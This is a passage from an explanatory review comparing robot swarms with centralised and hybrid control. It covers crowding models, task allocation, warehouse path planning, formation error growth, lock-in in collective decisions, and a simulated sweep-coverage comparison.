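Hamann and Reina answer this question with a model in which each robot is solo, interacting or blocked. Solo robots that meet others start interacting, for example by steering around each other. An interacting robot goes back to working alone when it finishes, but becomes blocked if it meets other interacting or blocked robots. A blocked robot must return to the interacting state before it can work alone. Seven rates control these changes. Blocked robots produce nothing, so the group's output is the number of solo robots times their productivity, plus the number of interacting robots times theirs.

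The simplest case has no blocking, and only solo robots are productive. Suppose each of the s solo robots starts interacting at a rate kN, because it meets more robots in a larger group, and each interaction ends at a rate m. In equilibrium, as many robots start interacting as stop:

ksN = m(N − s), so s = N / (1 + (k/m)N)

This is Amdahl's law with k/m in place of σ and N in place of N − 1. Output therefore levels off if robots lose time only in proportion to the number of others around them. Liu and colleagues' formula for travel times outside large jams has the same form.

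If robots can also block one another, and the rates are equal in a suitable way, the result is approximately

s = N / (1 + (k/m)N + (k/m)²N²)

which has the squared term of the Universal Scalability Law. By this formula, output peaks at N = m/k, and at that size a third of the robots are working, a third are interacting and a third are blocked. With k/m = 0.02, the best group has 50 robots, of which only about 17 are working at any moment. A swarm's output can therefore decline without any group-wide messaging, as long as blocked robots can block others.

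Hamann and Reina fitted the model to earlier simulations of robots collecting items. When the robots could pass through each other, output levelled off because the items were running out. When the robots had solid bodies, output levelled off and then fell steeply. This contrast is better evidence that blocking causes the decline than the model's close fits, because a model with up to nine adjustable numbers can fit many curves. The model also assumes that any robot is equally likely to meet any other, which is untrue in a warehouse with aisles.

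### When two robots do more than twice the work

In Hamann and Reina's model, superlinear gains can occur when interacting robots are more productive than solo ones. The Universal Scalability Law represents these gains with a negative σ, which then measures the benefit of working together instead of time lost in queues. With σ = −0.1 and κ = 0.005, 15 robots do the work of 23 working alone. At 20 robots (−σ/κ), coordination overhead cancels this advantage.

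Some computer scientists have argued that superlinear gains are impossible, because one processor could imitate N processors by doing their work in turn. Hamann and Reina reply that a new unit usually adds more than one resource. A new processor also adds fast memory, and with enough processors the whole problem may fit into that memory. A new robot adds its own motors, sensors and body. They cite an experiment in which three joined robots crossed a gap that a single robot could not have crossed even with unlimited time.

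To test whether adding robots helps, the task must stay the same for every team size. For example, if the robots have to cross a gap, widening it with each added robot could stop every team from crossing, even if the extra robots helped.

As with Hecker and Moses's measure of scalability, a baseline of one robot can make such gains look too large. If it takes two robots to pull a stick out of the ground, one robot alone pulls out none, so the speedup from using two is infinite. Hamann and colleagues suggest using the first part of the curve to judge how many robots have to work together. In their stick-pulling simulation, performance rose almost immediately when one or two robots were enough to pull a stick, but stayed low at first when it took three or four.

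### Dividing robots among several jobs

If each job has its own best group size, a fleet's owner has to decide how many robots to send to each job. Atasoy Bingöl, Töpfer and colleagues (2025) give a method for this in *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots*. They tested it on simulated robots that drive over black and white tiles and vote on which colour is more common.

Larger groups were more accurate when the robots could pass through each other, but when they had to avoid each other, accuracy declined beyond about 10 to 15 robots on a 36-by-36-unit floor. Whenever a robot detected another within 4.5 units ahead, it turned on the spot and collected no new samples until it moved on. Fifteen robots spread evenly over that floor each have an average of about 0.7 others within 4.5 units, so interference can start to matter while the floor still looks nearly empty.

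The method first gives every task one robot. It then gives each further robot to the task whose accuracy would rise by the largest percentage, and stops when no task would benefit. Atasoy Bingöl and colleagues proved that this is the best allocation if the percentage gain shrinks with every robot added. They score the mission by multiplying the task accuracies, because they count the mission as a failure if any task fails.

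Suppose a lone robot is right 81% of the time on an easy floor and 54% of the time on a hard one. Robots are added in pairs, because an even-numbered group is no more accurate than a group with one robot fewer. The first pair would raise accuracy by 12% on the easy floor and by 3% on the hard one, so it goes to the easy floor. The second pair goes there too, because it would still raise accuracy by 5%. A third pair would raise it by only 2%, so that pair goes to the hard floor, where the gain is 3%.

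As a result, small swarms should concentrate on easy tasks and large swarms on hard ones. The researchers had expected that hard tasks should get more robots at every swarm size. When performance rises in a straight line as robots are added, a large swarm is split almost equally among the tasks. When performance rises and then falls, each task gets robots only up to its peak. In a test with six such tasks, the peaks were between 22 and 100 robots and added up to 322, so a swarm of 2,000 left 1,678 robots idle.

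This is hybrid control, because a central computer allocates the robots before they set out. The computer needs every task's curve in advance and doesn't reassign robots if some break down.

### Planned traffic gets crowded too

A coordinator can prevent collisions and find ways around jams, but it can't fit two robots into the same place. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) simulates a central planner that finds the robots' routes one after another, each avoiding the routes it has already planned. A neural network chooses the order. One warehouse was fairly open, with obstacles on 15% of the floor, and the other had obstacles on 57% of it. These are the numbers of tasks completed in 800 time steps:

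| Robots | Open: per robot | Open: total | Tight: per robot | Tight: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 31.8 | 2,544 | 18.4 | 1,470 |
| 100 | 28.8 | 2,884 | 15.4 | 1,538 |
| 120 | 25.6 | 3,067 | 11.3 | 1,357 |

Output per robot falls in both warehouses as robots are added. In the open one, total output is still rising at 120 robots, though the last 20 add much less than the 20 before them. In the tight one, total output peaks at about 100 robots and then falls, as it does in a crowded swarm. In *Enhancing Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Cache Mechanism* (2025), throughput also dropped in one test with 256 robots, probably because of congestion.

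Planning can still raise the number of robots at which output peaks. In the tight warehouse, a decentralised rule that had robots settle who goes first one step at a time did best with 60 robots, which completed 477 tasks. With its best settings, the central planner could use 100 robots and completed 1,740. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern. At low densities, robots that drove straight towards their goals and turned at random when blocked did almost as well as centrally planned robots. But their best rate at any density was only about 30% of the planner's best. The planner needed far more computing.

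Coordination seems to help most in heavy traffic. In *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (2026), looking further ahead reduced the demand for head-on moves among 400 warehouse robots by 39% and raised throughput by 9%. With 200 robots, it raised throughput by only 3%.

The kind of planning also matters. If every robot takes its own shortest route, many routes pass through the same places. In *Lifelong LaCAM with Local Guidance for Lifelong MAPF*, Arita and Okumura (2026) used a central planner to steer 800 robots away from predicted congestion. On a map with bottlenecks, the robots completed 81% more tasks than with an earlier central planner.

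### Does the space grow with the group?

All these declines come from adding robots to a fixed space. *Dynamic, Decentralized Spatial Code Reuse for OCDMA LiDAR in Robot Swarms* (2026) distinguishes this from a swarm that spreads over a larger area as it grows, which keeps its density constant. With the constants in the worked example above, 88 robots in one warehouse do the work of 13. If they are split between two identical warehouses, each with 44 robots and its own drop-off point, together they do the work of 31.

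The right test depends on what the owner wants to know. An owner with one building needs to know how many robots it can hold, while one who wants to survey more farmland with more robots has little reason to worry about crowding. A paper that calls a swarm scalable should therefore report whether the area grew with the number of robots.

Experiments at constant density can reveal some limits on scalability, although Hamann and colleagues argue that they provide no information about it because they remove the interference that limits a swarm. Such experiments can't show where crowding begins. But as the area grows, trips to a single drop-off point get longer, and robots that have to keep a formation run into another problem even if every gap between them starts at the right size.

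### Small errors in a large formation

*Coherence in Large-Scale Networks* (Bamieh, Jovanović and colleagues, 2011) analyses vehicles meant to keep fixed distances from one another despite random disturbances, such as gusts of wind. Each vehicle corrects its course using only measurements of nearby vehicles. The paper calculates how far the vehicles stray from the positions they would have in a rigid formation.

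Local correction works badly against errors spread across the whole formation. If a convoy of 100 vehicles becomes a metre too long, each gap is only about a centimetre too wide. Each vehicle therefore makes only a tiny correction, and the convoy recovers slowly while new disturbances keep arriving.

The mathematics treats the errors as waves along a line of N vehicles. If n waves fit into the line, the strength of local correction is roughly proportional to (n/N)², so it is weakest for the longest waves. Random disturbances build up in inverse proportion to that strength, which makes the variance of each wave proportional to N²/n². (Variance is the average squared error.) Adding up the waves and dividing by the number of vehicles gives a variance per vehicle proportional to

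N × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)

The sum in brackets never exceeds 1.65, so the variance grows in proportion to N. This applies when vehicles must agree on a single number, such as a heading. In a formation where each vehicle measures position and velocity only relative to its neighbours, both corrections are weak for long waves. The variance of each wave is then proportional to N⁴/n⁴, and the variance per vehicle grows as N³.

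Grids do better than lines because long waves make up a smaller share of all the possible waves. In the table, M is the total number of vehicles. The figures in brackets show how much the typical error (the square root of the variance) grows when a formation goes from 100 vehicles to 1,000:

| What each vehicle measures | Line | Flat grid | Three-dimensional grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and velocity relative to neighbours only | M³ (32 times) | M (3.2 times) | M^(1/3) (1.5 times) |
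| The same, plus its own absolute position or velocity | M (3.2 times) | log M (1.2 times) | No lasting growth |
| The same, plus both absolute position and velocity | No lasting growth | No lasting growth | No lasting growth |

A long convoy is therefore the worst case, and a three-dimensional formation of drones is much easier to hold together. In a simulation of 100 vehicles in a line, the gaps between neighbours stayed fairly steady while the convoy as a whole slowly stretched and shrank. Bamieh and colleagues don't consider this a safety problem, but it could reduce how much traffic a road carries.

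Bamieh and colleagues proved that the errors grow at these rates under any local rule of the same general type if the effort each vehicle can make is limited. Vehicles could compensate by correcting more strongly as the formation grows, but real motors have limits. The proof covers linear rules that are the same for every vehicle, on a regular grid whose opposite edges are joined. Whether giving vehicles different rules would reduce this kind of error was an open question.

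A shared global reference solves the problem. If every vehicle can measure its own position and velocity in the same coordinates, for example by satellite, it can correct its own error without waiting for its neighbours to detect it. Friction also helps a little, because air or water resistance depends on a vehicle's own speed. This has the same effect as some absolute velocity measurement and moves the formation from the first row of the table to the second.

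This solution gives up some of a swarm's decentralisation. The vehicles need no coordinator on the way, but someone has to assign each one its place in the moving formation beforehand, and they all depend on the same positioning signal. If an attacker jams that signal, the vehicles must go back to steering by their neighbours.

The formation result also shows that the usual argument from locality is incomplete, because the formation gets worse at keeping its shape as it grows, even though each vehicle's work stays the same. Robots that collect items don't have to hold a formation, so they avoid this problem, but they still have to queue at the drop-off point.

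## Do swarms cope better when conditions change?

Swarms tend to respond faster than a coordinator to changes that affect only a few robots, such as an obstacle in one robot's path. They can be much slower when every robot has to respond, such as when the target moves. Once the robots in a swarm have agreed on an option, they may also stick to it after a better one appears.

### Local and global changes

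Suppose 10,000 robots stand in a square of 100 by 100, and each can send messages only to the robots right next to it. A message needs about 100 hops to cross the group. If each hop takes 0.1 seconds, the last robot gets the message after 10 seconds. A working coordinator might need 0.5 seconds to receive a report and send everyone new orders. These times are assumptions, but they show how the comparison depends on who has to respond:

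| Change | Robots that must respond | Swarm | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A box falls in front of a robot | 1 | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| An aisle closes | About 120, all within five hops | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| The target moves | 10,000 | 10 s | 0.5 s |

The number of hops grows with the width of the group, which for a flat group is proportional to the square root of the number of robots. A flat group of 25 robots needs only about five hops, so it loses nothing by having no coordinator. Drones that fill a cube need fewer hops than a flat group of the same size, and 10,000 of them are only about 22 hops across.

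How much a ten-second delay matters depends on the task. Drones flying at 10 metres a second would cover 100 metres on their old course before the last of them got the message, compared with 5 metres under a coordinator. The delay would matter little for warehouse robots that need several minutes to reach the new target. The coordinator's half-second doesn't include the time before somebody reports the change, and in both designs a robot or a person has to notice it first.

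A more serious weakness of a relay is that false reports travel as fast as true ones. If one robot's faulty sensor wrongly indicates that the target has moved, the whole swarm sets off in the wrong direction ten seconds later. Designers therefore often make the robots vote, which takes much longer than relaying and sometimes fails altogether.

### How agreement becomes lock-in

Voting works by positive feedback. Robots that favour an option recruit their neighbours, which recruit others, until nearly all of them agree. The same feedback makes it hard for the swarm to switch when a better option appears, because the few robots that find it are recruited back by their neighbours, almost all of which favour the old one. Roboticists call this lock-in. *Lightweight Change Detection for Adaptive Collective Perception in Dynamic Environments* (Siemensma, Travassos and colleagues, 2026) describes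 it as a decision that the robots can't reverse whatever they observe.

In *When less is more*, Talamali, Saha and colleagues (2021) studied lock-in with 50 Kilobots, cheap laboratory robots that move about a centimetre a second. The robots had to agree on the best of several virtual sites in an arena one metre square. Each site had a quality between 0 and 1, which a robot could estimate from up to 20 cm away with a typical error of 0.1. A robot that estimates a site of quality 0.6 and one of quality 0.8 once each will rank them wrongly about 8% of the time.

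Each robot remembers one site and its estimated quality, and follows these rules:

1. Every half-second, it broadcasts the site's location with a probability equal to the estimated quality, so better sites get more votes.
2. Every two seconds, it reads one of the messages it has received. If the message names a different site, the robot drops its own site and stops broadcasting.
3. It then heads for the new site, though later messages can redirect it. When it arrives, it estimates the quality for itself and starts broadcasting again.
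4. If it comes across a site that seems clearly better than its own, it may switch without any message.

Each run began with all 50 robots favouring a blue site of quality 0.6, just after a red site of quality 0.8 had appeared. A run counted as a success if, on average, more than 80% of the robots favoured red during the last ten minutes. With a communication range of 10 cm, the swarm succeeded in all 100 simulations and all six trials with real robots. When every robot could communicate with every other, the swarm didn't reliably adapt. In simpler simulations with sites of quality 0.7 and 0.8, fully connected swarms of more than ten robots never adapted.

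In a fully connected swarm, the first robot to favour red receives only votes for blue, so it drops red the next time it reads a message. Meanwhile, each of the other robots receives an average of 0.8 votes for red and 28.8 for blue (48 robots times 0.6) every half-second, so the chance that it reads a vote for red is under 3%. A robot that does read one must travel to the red site before it can recruit anyone. A 30 cm trip takes about 30 seconds, during which the robot reads about fifteen more messages, nearly all for blue.

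With a range of 10 cm, a robot has only about 1.5 neighbours on average. When a robot that favours red meets one that favours blue, there are often no other votes to compete with theirs. The red robot broadcasts more often, so it is more likely to convert the blue one than to be converted. Red can then spread from a few robots to the whole swarm.

Adding robots to the same arena has the same effect as increasing their range. With 500 robots in the arena, each would have about 16 neighbours within 10 cm. Crowding can therefore make a swarm less adaptable as well as less productive.

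Very short communication ranges were not ideal either, because robots that seldom meet take a long time to spread news of a better site. At long ranges, news rarely spread, but when it did, it spread quickly. With perfect sensors, the robots did best without communicating, since each could find and correctly judge the better site alone. When sensors make errors, robots need enough votes from others to correct them, but not so many that the majority overrides every discovery.

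The swarm risked getting locked in to its old choice only while that site remained acceptable. When the best site disappeared, the swarm always adapted, because robots that returned to it estimated its quality as zero and stopped voting for it. The swarm was also less likely to leave a good site than a poor one for the same improvement, which the owner may want if moving takes a lot of time or energy.

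A coordinator could avoid this kind of lock-in by averaging the robots' estimates. With five independent estimates of each site, it would misrank two sites with qualities of 0.6 and 0.8 less than once in a thousand times. Talamali and colleagues didn't test a coordinator. They had in mind very simple devices for places such as blood vessels and the ocean floor, where central control may be impossible.

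### When more communication helps

*The Hidden Benefits of Limited Communication and Slow Sensing* (Aust, Talamali and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test in simulation with a different task. Fifty Kilobots had to decide whether a floor had more blue or yellow tiles. They all started in favour of blue, although yellow had become more common. A newly recruited robot sampled the floor for a while before it voted at full strength, and the researchers could vary how long this took.

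Longer communication ranges again made the swarm less likely to adapt when sampling took a minute. The effect disappeared when sampling was quick, because new recruits could recruit others before the majority won them back. The effect therefore depends on slow recruitment, and designers who speed up recruitment can safely give their robots a longer range.

At short range, however, the swarm adapted only when sampling was slow, partly because slower sampling gives more accurate estimates. But when Aust and colleagues fixed the size of the errors and varied only the time, slower recruitment still helped swarms with noisy sensors, for reasons they couldn't explain.

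Shorter ranges also stop being an advantage when robots share their observations instead of votes. In simulations by Siemensma and colleagues, robots drove over black and white tiles and sent every sample to their neighbours. Each robot kept its own estimate of the proportion of white tiles, based on all the samples it had taken or received.

An estimate like this can also be slow to change. If a robot has 600 samples from a floor that was 70% white, and the floor becomes 30% white, the robot needs another 600 samples before its average falls to 50%. A coordinator that averaged all its past data would have the same problem.

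The remedy is for each robot to detect the change and discard its old estimate. The robot adds up how far new samples depart from its estimate, subtracting a small allowance each time so that chance differences don't accumulate, and starts again when the total passes a threshold. With an allowance of 0.05 and a threshold of 10, a change from 70% to 30% white floor adds 0.35 per sample on average, so the robot detects it after about 29 samples. A change from 55% to 45% adds only 0.05 per sample and takes about 200 samples to detect. Detection may take even longer in practice, because the estimate drifts towards the new value in the meantime.

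Halfway through each 20-minute run, Siemensma and colleagues swapped the shares of black and white tiles. The table gives the average delay before robots detected this, with the share of changes they detected in brackets:

| Share of white tiles | Five robots, all in contact | Eight robots, range of three body lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 70% to 30% | 20 s (100%) | 62 s (98%) |
| 60% to 40% | 49 s (99%) | 147 s (94%) |
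| 55% to 45% | 131 s (88%) | 214 s (78%) |

The robots with the shorter range were slower every time, even though there were more of them. The two groups differ in more than range, so the table doesn't isolate its effect, but the direction of the difference makes sense. In Talamali's swarm, a robot reads one message and ignores the rest, so votes compete, whereas here every sample adds to the evidence. The finding that less communication is better therefore seems to apply to particular ways of voting, not to swarms in general.

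Fast detection also brought false alarms, which made up about a third to a half of all alarms in these tests. Robots also raised false alarms when the tiles formed clusters or stripes but the share of white tiles stayed the same, because samples taken close together were then no longer independent. Taking samples further apart reduced the problem. The method also needs plenty of samples. *Bayesian Decentralized Decision-making for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) notes that earlier methods of this kind depend on qualities that robots can sample easily and immediately. If robots have to judge how often something rare happens, they may wait a long time for evidence that its frequency has changed.

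Another way to prevent lock-in is to keep the swarm from agreeing completely. Prasetyo, De Masi and Ferrante (2019), in *Collective decision making in dynamic environments*, added stubborn robots that never switch opinion. A few were enough to make the swarm adaptable, but adding more reduced its performance. Letting robots switch at random also worked. More frequent switching made the swarm adapt faster but decide less accurately.

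In this model, larger swarms adapted better, the opposite of what Talamali and colleagues found. The stubborn robots probably explain the difference, since they keep voting for the alternative however large the majority against them. But as Talamali and colleagues point out, stubborn robots have to know the alternatives in advance, so they can't prepare a swarm for a site that nobody expected. The robots in *Plasticity in Collective Decision-Making for Robots*, by Divband Soorati, Krome and colleagues, have the same limitation, since they also start with information about the options.

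### Slower robots in a warehouse and a disaster zone

Foraging swarms don't have to agree on anything, so lock-in is less of a concern. Harwell and Gini tested how four foraging algorithms cope when the robots' top speed changes during a run. In two simulated warehouses, of about 500 and 2,000 square metres, robots carrying objects abruptly slowed by up to 40% and later sped up again. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, all the robots' speeds rose and fell gradually, as they might in a passing storm, and the objects they were looking for also moved.

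| Algorithm | How the robots work | Warehouses | Search and rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRW | Wander at random, with no memory | Better than DPO | Among the best |
| DPO | Remember where they saw objects, with memories that fade | Worst | Among the worst |
| STOCHM | Can split trips at depots in fixed places | Good when disturbances were strong | Among the worst |
| STOCHX | Can also create and move between depots of their own | Generally the best | Among the best at reacting |

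Except where noted in the table, the rankings cover both reactivity (performance that follows changing conditions) and adaptability (performance that stays the same as conditions change). In search and rescue, the random walk was significantly more adaptable than DPO and STOCHM when disturbances were strong. No other differences in adaptability were significant, and the four algorithms were largely equivalent when disturbances were weak.

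The random walk probably did well because it has no memory that can become outdated. Robots that remember where an object was will waste a trip if it has moved. STOCHX uses more information than the random walk, but its robots can switch tasks and build new depots as needed. More complex behaviour helped only when it included a way to respond to the change.

The practical size of these differences is hard to judge. Harwell and Gini base their conclusions on rankings and statistical significance, and their distances don't translate directly into a percentage of lost deliveries. The distances also favour swarms with low output, so STOCHX's lower output in the larger warehouse may account for part of its lead there.

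The tests were also fairly gentle. Each run lasted about two cycles of disturbance in the warehouse and one in search and rescue. When the robots slow down, each is affected directly and doesn't need to be told, so the experiments don't test how well information spreads through a swarm. All four algorithms are decentralised, although an outside process maintains the depots in STOCHM, so the results show which swarms cope best but not whether a central coordinator would have done better.

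### Replanning and fixed plans

Central control can handle many kinds of change well if the coordinator keeps replanning. The warehouse planners that steer hundreds of simulated robots replan constantly because new tasks keep arriving. The designer has to foresee, for instance, that aisles can close, but not which one will close or when.

A fixed plan is much more fragile. *Multi-robot coordination for connectivity recovery after unpredictable environment changes* (2025) describes a mission in which one robot has to reach a goal while others form a chain that relays its messages to a base station. The robots plan the chain from an initial map. If a door closes or a new obstacle appears, the chain can break, and the base may then be unable to send a new plan because it has lost its link to the robots. In the paper's method, the robots work out among themselves how to restore the chain and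 complete the mission.

This is probably the strongest case for decentralised adaptation, but the robots still begin with a map and a plan. *Facultative Swarming* (2026) proposes a similar mix of central control and self-organisation for robot teams in general. A team would start under central control and switch to self-organisation when conditions required it, such as when communication channels failed or became overloaded. It would have the efficiency of central control for as long as the coordinator could reach the robots.

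Adapting without a coordinator isn't always worth the effort. In *Practical Handling of Dynamic Environments in Decentralised Multi-Robot Patrol*, Ward, Richards and Hunt (2025) had robots repeatedly visit a set of places while the routes between them became easier or harder to use. Robots that tracked these changes and adjusted did significantly better than realistic alternatives when the routes changed a lot. In other cases, tracking was unnecessary or impractical. One likely reason is that a robot's information is useless if the route has changed again by the time another robot needs it.

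A swarm's local rules, like a central planner, can handle changes their designers allowed for but can fail when a change is of a kind nobody considered. For example, if the timers in Milner's warehouse never went blank, robots could keep following old trails after the delivery area had moved.

Very few studies, even from 2025 and 2026, change conditions partway through a task for both a decentralised team and a centrally controlled one. *DynaHMRC* (2026) comes close, with robots that use language models to plan tasks whose goals can change. Its decentralised team generally succeeded more often than a team with a central planner, which could be slow to react to new goals. But the central planner had to consider the whole task in a single pass, and according to the paper, breaking the problem into stages could improve it. The decentralised robots also coordinated as a team from time to time,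 so they weren't a swarm in the strict sense. Because the comparison was between two complete systems, it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from having no central planner.

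## What happens when swarm, hybrid and central control are given the same task?

When researchers give swarms and more centralised teams the same job, the centralised teams usually finish sooner. In the most detailed comparison, they also did the job more thoroughly. Robot failures reduced the swarms' performance less, but only enough for the swarms to match the centralised teams. However, the swarms in that comparison moved almost at random, and no coordinator failed.

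Jamshidpey, Wahby and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in simulation in *Centralization vs. decentralization in multi-robot sweep coverage with ground robots and UAVs*. The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Artificial Life and Robotics* (Jamshidpey, Wahby and colleagues, 2025). The task was sweep coverage, in which robots have to visit every part of an area and, ideally, spend the same time in each. Four, eight or 16 e-puck ground robots swept a floor four metres square, divided into 256 cells, with 100 to 300 small obstacles. The e-pucks could sense objects only a few centimetres away and couldn't work out their own positions.

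### Five ways to sweep a floor

The five designs run from least to most centralised:

1. **Random walk.** Each robot drives straight ahead, steers around objects and turns in a random direction at the edge of the floor.
2. **Beacons.** The robots do the same, but drones hover at random points above them. A drone that sees more than a quarter of the robots tells them to move away.
3. **Hybrid formation.** The robots move in a line under three drones, which organise themselves into a hierarchy. The leading drone flies back and forth across the floor. Each drone sees less than a fifth of the floor.
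4. **Centralised formation.** The robots sweep in the same kind of line, but a single drone sees the whole floor and directs them all.
5. **Precomputed plan.** A computer divides the floor into lanes before the start and gives each robot its own. A drone that sees everything keeps the robots on their routes.

The robots avoid obstacles by themselves in all five designs, so even the last two include some local control. The formations and the plan stop after one sweep. The two random designs have no natural end, so the researchers stopped them once no robot had found a new cell for a set time.

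Jamshidpey and colleagues ran 50 trials of each design in each setting, 2,000 in all. These are the averages for eight robots across the three obstacle levels:

| Design | Floor covered | Time steps | Unevenness of visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 92.3% | 7,702 | 54% |
| Beacons | 91.5% | 7,817 | 56% |
| Hybrid formation | 99.9% | 4,101 | 33% |
| Centralised formation | 100% | 4,101 | 29% |
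| Precomputed plan | 99.99% | 3,633 | 11% |

Unevenness is roughly the typical gap between the time spent in a cell and the median time, as a share of the average time per cell. It is converted from the researchers' uniformity score, which uses absolute times and so gives worse results for designs that run for longer. The random designs were the least even on both measures.

Random robots are slow to finish because they spend more and more of their time on ground that another robot has already covered. In the researchers' preliminary tests, the share of the floor that a random walk had missed fell from 11.2% after 20,000 steps to 6.4% after 25,000 and 3.8% after 30,000. Each extra 5,000 steps removed a little over 40% of what was left. The missed share u after t steps therefore follows a simple formula:

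u = e^(−ct)

The preliminary tests evidently used a slower set-up, since the main trials reached similar coverage in a third of the time. With eight robots and 100 obstacles, the random walk stopped after 7,624 steps on average, with 6.5% of the floor still uncovered, so c is about 0.00036. At that rate, it would have covered about 77% of the floor by step 4,101, when both formations had finished, and would have needed about 13,000 steps to reach 99%.

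### When half the robots stop

To test fault tolerance, Jamshidpey and colleagues stopped two, four or six of the eight robots at step 400 and left them on the floor. With four robots stopped, the random walk covered 82% by the end of its sweep and the beacon design covered 80%. The two formations each covered 62%, and the precomputed plan covered 59%.

The random designs look much more robust, but they took about 9,000 steps, against 4,101 for the formations and about 3,400 for the plan. The researchers therefore also compared coverage at equal times, and the advantage vanished. The formations and the plan were generally as good or better, though the hybrid sometimes dipped slightly below the random designs, and with six robots stopped all five designs were about equal. The formula gives a rough idea of the numbers if c falls in proportion to the robots still working:

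| Robots stopped | Centralised formation, step 4,101 | Random walk, step 4,101 (estimate) | Random walk, end of sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 77% | 94% |
| 2 | 81% | 68% | 91% |
| 4 | 62% | 55% | 82% |
| 6 | 42% | 38% | 61% |

The same calculation correctly predicts that the random walk with four robots stopped would cover 82% by the end of its sweep, so the estimates are probably close.

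The formations lose coverage when a robot stops because no other robot takes its place, which leaves a strip of floor unswept. In the random walk, robots are not assigned parts of the floor, so the remaining robots eventually reach most of it.

Milner's measure of robustness, R, exaggerates the random walk's advantage if it is calculated from the final scores. With half the robots stopped, R is 0.38 for the random walk and 0.12 for the centralised formation. Both count as robust, and the random walk seems far more so, but it overtook the formation only by running for more than twice as long.

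### More robots, more obstacles

The scaling tests used 100 obstacles. Each entry gives the floor covered and the number of steps:

| Robots | Random walk | Beacons | Both formations | Precomputed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 82%, 9,602 | 81%, 10,330 | 100%, 7,840 | 100%, 6,643 |
| 8 | 94%, 7,624 | 92%, 7,612 | 100%, 4,101 | 100%, 3,392 |
| 16 | 98%, 5,355 | 98%, 5,482 | 100%, 1,702 | 100%, 1,778 |

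With four times as many robots, the formations finished 4.6 times as fast. This superlinear gain probably comes from the width of the floor. It is 16 cells wide, so a line of 16 robots can sweep it in one pass without turning back.

The random walk scaled well from four to 16 robots, but from a very low starting point. Its rate c was about 0.00018 with four robots, 0.00036 with eight and 0.00070 with 16, so it explored almost exactly in proportion to the number of robots. At every size, it would have needed three to four times as long as the formations to cover 99% of the floor. Jamshidpey and colleagues conclude that the decentralised designs scaled worse overall, because they stayed slower at every size and their uniformity scores got worse as robots joined. This seems too harsh on the random walk, whose uniformity score got worse mainly because a larger group spends more robot time on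 the floor before it stops. As a share of the average time per cell, its unevenness fell from about 65% with four robots to 44% with 16.

Increasing the number of obstacles from 100 to 300 made little difference to coverage, which fell by about one percentage point in the random designs and by 0.2 points or less in the others. The precomputed plan slowed down by 14%, which cut its time advantage over the formations from 17% to 6%. These trials showed no sign that decentralised robots cope better with clutter, which some earlier work had suggested. However, the clutter was mild, with even 300 of the four-centimetre blocks taking up only 3% of the floor, and the researchers had designed the plan's avoidance routine for blocks of that size.

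### Which side do the limits favour?

No supervising drone ever failed, which favours the centralised formation and the plan because they depend on a single drone, while the random walk uses none. The effect of losing that drone would depend on what the ground robots did next. In the hybrid design, robots that lose contact with the drones go back to a random walk. If the centralised formation had the same fallback, it would presumably perform about as well as the random walk after losing its drone, and it would keep whatever it had already covered. Without a fallback, the sweep would end.

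The centralised designs also couldn't replan after robots stopped, which favours the swarms, probably by a lot. Four robots in formation covered the whole floor in 7,840 steps. If the four survivors had regrouped at step 400 and started again, they would have finished by about step 8,240, plus the time needed to regroup. The random walk with four survivors ran until step 9,275 and covered 82%. A coordinator that detected the failures and replanned the formation would therefore probably have covered more of the floor in less time than the random walk.

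The floor stayed the same size, so density rose with the number of robots. Jamshidpey and colleagues think the decentralised designs might have scaled much better at constant density. However, crowding can hardly have held back the random walk, since its rate of exploration rose in proportion to the number of robots. A larger floor would help the swarms mainly by making it harder for a single drone to see everything.

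The centralised designs also benefit from having no communication bottleneck. One drone can easily direct 16 robots, but Jamshidpey and colleagues expect that bottlenecks and delays might appear in much larger groups, such as 500 robots.

Two features of the set-up also help the more centralised designs. The clock started only once the robots were in position, so the formations didn't have to spend any time forming up. The researchers also left the drones out of the group size. The random walk used none, so it had less equipment and far less information than its rivals, as well as a different kind of control. (A fair test would try to separate these.)

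### Were these good swarms?

The random walk was a fair example of its kind, as Jamshidpey and colleagues chose it after trying five types of random movement. In preliminary tests, it covered 96.2% of the floor after 30,000 steps, about the same as a version in which robots left trails, as ants do (96.4%).

The beacon design was weaker, with results no better than using no drones at all. Its drones only drive robots away from crowded spots, without telling them where to go. Jamshidpey and colleagues compare it with an earlier simulated swarm that covered 99.7% of its area on average. In that swarm, some robots park temporarily as beacons and guide the others towards unexplored ground, so the group moves through the building together instead of wandering at random. The researchers place that system halfway between their beacon design and their hybrid, but most roboticists would call it a swarm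 because it worked without global information.

The trials are therefore good evidence that an organised sweep beats random search. They are much weaker evidence that central control beats a well-designed swarm, because no swarm in them could organise a sweep. The hybrid's results suggest that organisation mattered more than a view of the whole floor. It covered almost as much as the centralised formation, and only slightly less evenly, although none of its drones could see more than a fifth of the floor. (The equal times prove nothing, because both formations followed the same flight rule at the same speed.)

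### A hierarchy that the robots build themselves

The hybrid design applies a system that Zhu, Oguz and colleagues developed at IRIDIA and described in *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024). The robots choose a temporary leader, called the brain, and arrange themselves in levels below it. Each robot exchanges messages only with the robot directly above it (its parent) and the robots directly below it (its children).

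The hierarchy forms in four steps:

1. Every robot starts as the brain of a group of one. It carries a map of the group it wants to build, including who should connect to whom and where each robot should be relative to the others.
2. When two brains meet, they compare their groups, for example by size. The brain of the weaker group becomes a child of the other, and a tie is settled at random.
3. The brain gives each child the part of the map that lies below it. The child recruits robots to fill that part and divides its map among them in turn.
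4. A robot with more children than it needs can pass some up to its parent, which finds places for them elsewhere.

Once the group is moving, the robots pass information up the hierarchy and instructions down it. If a robot at the bottom detects a wall, it sends a short description to its parent, which combines it with reports from its other children and passes the result up. When the brain can tell that the passage is getting narrower, it chooses a narrower formation and sends new positions to its children, which do the same for theirs. A robot can still swerve around a small obstacle without asking the brain.

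If the robot acting as the brain fails, the nearest robot takes over and continues with the same map and goals. Any robot can become a brain because they all run the same program. Losing a brain therefore shouldn't stop the group, as long as the other robots notice the failure.

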